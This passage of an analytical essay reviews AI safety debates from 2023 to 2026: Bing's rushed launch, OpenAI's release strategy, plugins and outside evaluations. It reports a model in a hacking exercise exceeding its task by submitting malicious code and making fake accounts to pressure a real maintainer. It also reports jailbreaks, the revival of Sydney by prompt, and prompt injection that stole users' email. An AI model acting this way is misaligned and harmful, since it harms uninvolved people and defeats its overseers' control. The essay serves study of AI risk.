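Mowshowitz expected that nobody would eliminate all jailbreaks without "an unexpected innovation", and concluded that training a model to refuse would never make it safe in any meaningful sense. OpenAI conceded that jailbreaks still worked on GPT-4 and recommended monitoring users as well. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, still used other safeguards alongside trained refusals, including separate cybersecurity safeguards for its generally available models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers blocking classifiers and the monitoring of internal use.

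That is consistent with his prediction, although a prediction with an exception for unexpected innovations is hard to prove wrong. His conclusion goes too far, because a refusal that most people can't get around still prevents casual misuse. It is much less useful for keeping people from getting instructions for a weapon, since one working jailbreak shared online could be enough.

Models far stronger than GPT-4 now also provide some evidence on his prediction that RLHF would fail once a system was clever enough to fool its raters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it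 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off, so the rate of 9 in 43 can't be applied to ordinary use. But the result shows that training had not reliably kept a very capable model within its task. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. Its conduct didn't match the approved answers it gave, much as in the ship-dispatching experiment by Baines and colleagues.

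This is better evidence that such training can fail than that models learn to fool their raters, because a model can give the right answer and do the wrong thing without having learned to deceive anyone. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often remarked that they were being tested. Either better training or better recognition of tests would explain the drop in attacks.

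### Outside evaluation in 2026

Barnes's team, now METR, was still judging developers' safety claims in 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. ARC had tested a model directly in 2023, but the 2026 reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

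Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the quality of the alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. GPT-4's situation was similar. It was also safe mainly because it was not capable enough to be dangerous, which is less reassuring as models become more capable.

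Anthropic still made its own claims in the kind of language that had annoyed Mowshowitz. It thought it "very unlikely" that it had missed severe, pervasive misalignment, and thought any catastrophic harm from such misalignment only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". But its argument was far more detailed than OpenAI's single "probably", and made separate claims about hidden capabilities, training and monitoring that outsiders could dispute one by one.

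Evaluators had also moved towards Wentworth's position. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise, covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were already using internally, for which a test just before public release would come too late. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

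For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to private data, which ARC never had with GPT-4. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster.

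## What the companies' release decisions could show

Mowshowitz based much of his case on when Microsoft and OpenAI released their products, what the executives said, and how quickly each company changed course. Outsiders could see these things in early 2023, but they had nothing like METR's access.

Mowshowitz's first piece of evidence against Microsoft was how soon it released Bing's chatbot, about two and a half months after ChatGPT and in a state he called "so clearly not ready for prime time". He would not normally have expected such a release from a company like Microsoft, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told an interviewer that he was "most excited about starting a new race".

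Branwen suggested that Microsoft could gain by destroying Google's high profit margins on search advertising. He thought Nadella had therefore set a hard deadline, to launch just before Google announced its own chatbot. Mowshowitz called this "the core story", though neither of them offered a document or a witness for the deadline. There was better evidence that the launch had hurried Google. In a passage Mowshowitz quoted, Bloomberg described Google's parent company rushing out AI technology that it would normally have kept back as too unpredictable. Mowshowitz was worried that both companies behaved this way over search, where the stakes were much lower than they would be with AGI.

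### The earlier trial in India

The timing of the releases is weaker evidence than it looks, because Microsoft had begun work on its chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. In his next roundup, Mowshowitz relayed reports that Microsoft had been testing some form of Sydney in other countries for a year. He also linked to a November 2022 complaint on Microsoft's own website from a user who had argued with the chatbot about whether Elon Musk was running Twitter. The chatbot would not accept that he was. Mowshowitz concluded that Microsoft had "simply failed to notice problems". He acknowledged that the chatbot had probably changed a lot when Microsoft upgraded its model, and that any system shows new faults when far more people use it.

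Journalists soon filled in some of this. The November test was a public one in India, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, and users had already documented similar misbehaviour. Fortune (2023) also traced the trouble to India, months before Roose's conversation. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the trial at first, or anything it might have learned there, and considered such disclosure the bare minimum under Microsoft's own principle of transparency. It acknowledged that Microsoft had historically been a leader in AI safety and ethics. (In March, Microsoft laid off a team working on responsible AI. Mowshowitz remarked that he could have seen that headline coming.)

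So Microsoft had more time than Mowshowitz first supposed, and used it worse. Perhaps nobody with authority read the complaints, which would fit Parakhin's surprise at what users did to the chatbot in February. Or perhaps Microsoft knew about them and launched anyway. The Wall Street Journal's report of OpenAI's warning suggests the second explanation, since Microsoft went ahead despite it, according to The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

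A more serious allegation concerns the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies ran together. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release or use in a product. Microsoft also said the board had reviewed GPT-4.

But in April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. They also found that OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit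 is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The judge later dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but those claims were about OpenAI's turn towards profit, not the India test.

Microsoft's statement and these accounts can all be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the trial in India and before the launch in 2023. The board would then have reviewed the model too late for its first contact with the public, which the board existed to check. Mowshowitz had also allowed Microsoft the excuse that a later change of model made the Indian users' complaints unhelpful, but that excuse fails if those users already had GPT-4.

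Campbell did not think the model itself had posed much of a risk. She wanted companies to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful, a position close to Mowshowitz's 2023 argument about habits. The contrast between a careful OpenAI and a reckless Microsoft deserves some caution, since much of it comes from people at OpenAI. In *OpenAI #16* (2026), which covered the New Yorker article, Mowshowitz gave "No trust" as his short answer to the headline's question of whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could be trusted.

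### Bing as a fire alarm

Mowshowitz did not think the launch was all bad. He had long worried that AI systems would seem to do what people asked until they were powerful enough to take control, so nobody would get a useful warning. Bing frightened people while it was still too weak to do much. Even if it had somehow started hunting down users, Mowshowitz thought Microsoft could simply have shut it down. He hoped that this "fire alarm" would show the people building AI how hard their systems already were to predict, and that some of them would learn habits they would need later. (He did not think Altman had arranged it on purpose. "Oh, heavens no.")

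He could also see how it might make things worse. ChatGPT and Bing were drawing enormous resources into AI and setting off a race, which he thought horrendous. Other companies might notice how much attention Microsoft had got and forget that people were angry. Microsoft might also respond with precautions that hid the symptoms, so that nobody would see later warning signs. The staff would believe all was well because their jobs depended on believing it.

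Microsoft's chat limits are a fair test of that last fear. Microsoft capped each chat at five messages, which prevented the strangest conversations without changing the model, and also restricted the chatbot from talking about itself. Mowshowitz suspected that Microsoft set the daily cap partly to save money. On 24 February, a week after the limits came in, a user reported that he had brought Sydney back with a prompt. By then Microsoft was already loosening the caps.

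Microsoft did keep working on the fault, however. According to Business Today (2023), restoring long conversations without unexpected outbursts took several months of extensive work, and the chatbot still often gave wrong answers. The limits were crude but reasonable as a stopgap while Microsoft made the repairs. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the repairs fixed anything deeper than the outbursts.

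Mowshowitz wanted investors to deter unsafe AI releases if engineers would not. He wrote that it would help if a company's share price fell whenever it released an AI system without testing it or making it safe. At the least, he hoped to stop the norm from moving in the opposite direction. The share prices he cited were discouraging. Microsoft's shares fell from 272 dollars on 14 February to 258 on the 17th, as the Bing stories spread. He called this a 4% decline, though it is about 5%. Google's shares had lost about 10% after it demonstrated its own chatbot, although that demonstration contained fewer errors than Microsoft's. Over the month to 19 February, Microsoft's shares were still up 11%, compared with 5% for a fund tracking the whole American market and 1% for Google.

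Mowshowitz, who owned shares in both companies, took this as evidence that investors did not understand AI. He may be right, but another explanation is less favorable to his hope. Investors may have understood that they were watching a race and marked Google down for seeming to lose it, in which case the market would reward companies for hurrying. A few days of prices can't show which explanation is correct, because plenty of other news moves shares in companies of that size, but there is no sign in them that investors punished carelessness.

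### OpenAI's forecasters

In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that a release would set off a race, lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. This risk was one of its reasons for spending six months on safety work before the launch.

OpenAI also recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to the launch, such as its date, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and that announcing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would too. OpenAI noted that it had learned from recent launches that a quiet announcement can have limited effect, especially when a model has new abilities that anyone can use. In a separate study, it concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing demand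 there for competing products.

OpenAI then released GPT-4 without the further delay. Mowshowitz rewrote the passage as a short comic dialogue, in which the forecasters suggest not releasing the model, or delaying it, and OpenAI answers, "Yeah, sorry. No." But he added that he appreciated that OpenAI had asked and had used forecasters.

Both responses are fair. OpenAI's decision is evidence that it put something ahead of slowing the race, and outsiders know this only because OpenAI told them. How damning the decision is depends on how large the predicted effect was and how much would have been lost by waiting, and OpenAI gave neither figure. Turning down a six-month delay was a serious choice if it would have slowed the whole field by six months, but it hardly mattered if it would have slowed the field by a week. OpenAI also called its forecasting experimental. And by 14 March, GPT-4 had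 been answering questions in Bing for five weeks, so rivals already had much of their reason to speed up.

OpenAI's charter makes a stronger commitment about races. If another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing and help. It would typically do this when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In March 2023, nobody could say with much confidence that any project met that condition, so the promise did not restrain the launch of GPT-4.

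### The case for gradual release

In late February, Altman had published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a statement of OpenAI's reasons for releasing models. He argued that AGI could bring such large benefits that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. Developers therefore had to learn to build it safely, and they needed practical experience because ideas that look right in theory often turn out strangely in practice. In his view, the worst plan would be to keep everything in the laboratory and then release one enormously powerful system that had to work the first time. Releasing a series of weaker systems would let developers find their mistakes while the mistakes do little harm, and would give governments and the public time to adjust.

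OpenAI promised to be more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and wrote of the dangers, "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". It also favoured independent audits before releases. It said that at some point there should be outside review before new systems are trained, and agreed limits on how fast the computing used for them grows.

This is a good argument, and the Sydney episode supports it. Mowshowitz had granted that no hired team could match the internet at finding faults. His hope that Bing would serve as a fire alarm also rests on Altman's idea that people learn from failures while failures do little harm.

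Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by the statement and thought OpenAI's acknowledgement of existential risk was excellent. But he doubted that practice on weak systems would teach developers what they needed to know about strong ones, and he expected most methods that worked on weak systems to fail on strong ones. He thought one release would be the first dangerous one, and that there was a very good chance OpenAI would not realise this right away. The "one shot" would then still come, but it would look like another routine product launch. He also thought that every release would speed up the competition, and that a company whose business depended on releasing models would find it very difficult to stop.

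Most of this disagreement is about whether danger arrives gradually. Altman's method can work if a model slightly too weak to cause a catastrophe misbehaves in a way that people can recognise. But if the important abilities appear suddenly, or if a model behaves well until it is strong enough not to, people will learn the wrong lesson from the earlier releases. Sydney's insults could not settle which of these is true. The trial in India does expose a much more ordinary weakness in the plan, which is that gradual release is only useful if somebody reads the complaints and can delay the next stage. Microsoft tried its chatbot on a smaller public there first, and users reported the fault, but the company then released it more widely with the same sort of fault.

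Mowshowitz also thought outside review should happen before training because tests of a finished model may come too late, as Wentworth had argued about ARC's tests.

### The argument over plugins

OpenAI announced plugins nine days after releasing GPT-4 and presented them as another case of gradual release. It first gave access to a small group of users from a waiting list. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. They could also carry out prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read. OpenAI therefore limited its own browsing plugin to fetching pages, so that it could not submit forms, and ran the model's code in a sealed environment with no internet access.

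Mowshowitz thought this was better than nothing. He pointed out that users could get around the limits on one plugin by turning on another, and that Zapier, one of the first plugins, could connect ChatGPT to a person's private data and accounts. People had also discovered more than 80 unreleased plugins by changing a request to OpenAI's servers, and could use them because the only checks ran on the user's side.

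He argued that most of the risk from the plugins was not new. *GPT-4 Plugs In* says, "There is nothing OpenAI is doing here that can’t be done by the user." Programmers could already use OpenAI's programming interface to connect GPT-4 to the web, a bank account or anything else, and run it in a loop.

Mowshowitz thought plugins might add several things. People who couldn't program would now connect the model to outside tools, and would trust these connections because OpenAI offered them. Developers would have more reason to build them. Everyone might get into bad habits. OpenAI might also have trained the model to use plugins, which would make it better at using them than a user could make it by describing a tool in a prompt.

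Mowshowitz had at first missed that last possibility. A commenter called his argument "straight misinformation", objecting that a user can describe a tool to the model but cannot make it learn from its mistakes with the tool, whereas OpenAI can. Another reader asked whether OpenAI had said this. The commenter admitted to inferring it, "because plugins would simply not work otherwise", but also pointed to OpenAI's description of an experimental model that "knows when and how to use plugins". Mowshowitz read a post by Stephen Wolfram, whose company had made one of the first plugins. Wolfram explained that the final part of ChatGPT's training had taught it when to use the plugin. Mowshowitz corrected his post to say that he had presumed OpenAI was relying on prompts and "was wrong".

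The commenter was right about the training but overstated what followed from it. He thought reading the plugins' descriptions would use up too much of the limited text the model can take in at once. But according to OpenAI's announcement, ChatGPT does work this way. The user chooses some plugins, and ChatGPT puts their documentation into the conversation for the model to read. An outside programmer could copy this part of the system, though not the training.

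Mowshowitz still thought that GPT-4's capabilities had changed fairly little, but that the change for ordinary users was huge. He noted that people had already got the plugins working with other models, including Anthropic's Claude. This is decent evidence that the plugins did not require OpenAI's special training, though it does not show how much the training helped. One reader reported that even the trained model used Wolfram's plugin badly.

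Mowshowitz mainly drew a judgement about the companies from the episode. He wrote, as a criticism, that the plugins had shown "how much everyone involved values developing good habits". This is somewhat hard on OpenAI, which had tested the plugins, published what its testers found and held back some useful features. But *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (Willison, 2023) reported that in May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a web page could make ChatGPT pass on a user's private email through plugins. OpenAI's testers had warned about this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, two months earlier. A programmer could have built an equally vulnerable system before plugins existed, but now users could be exposed without writing any code.
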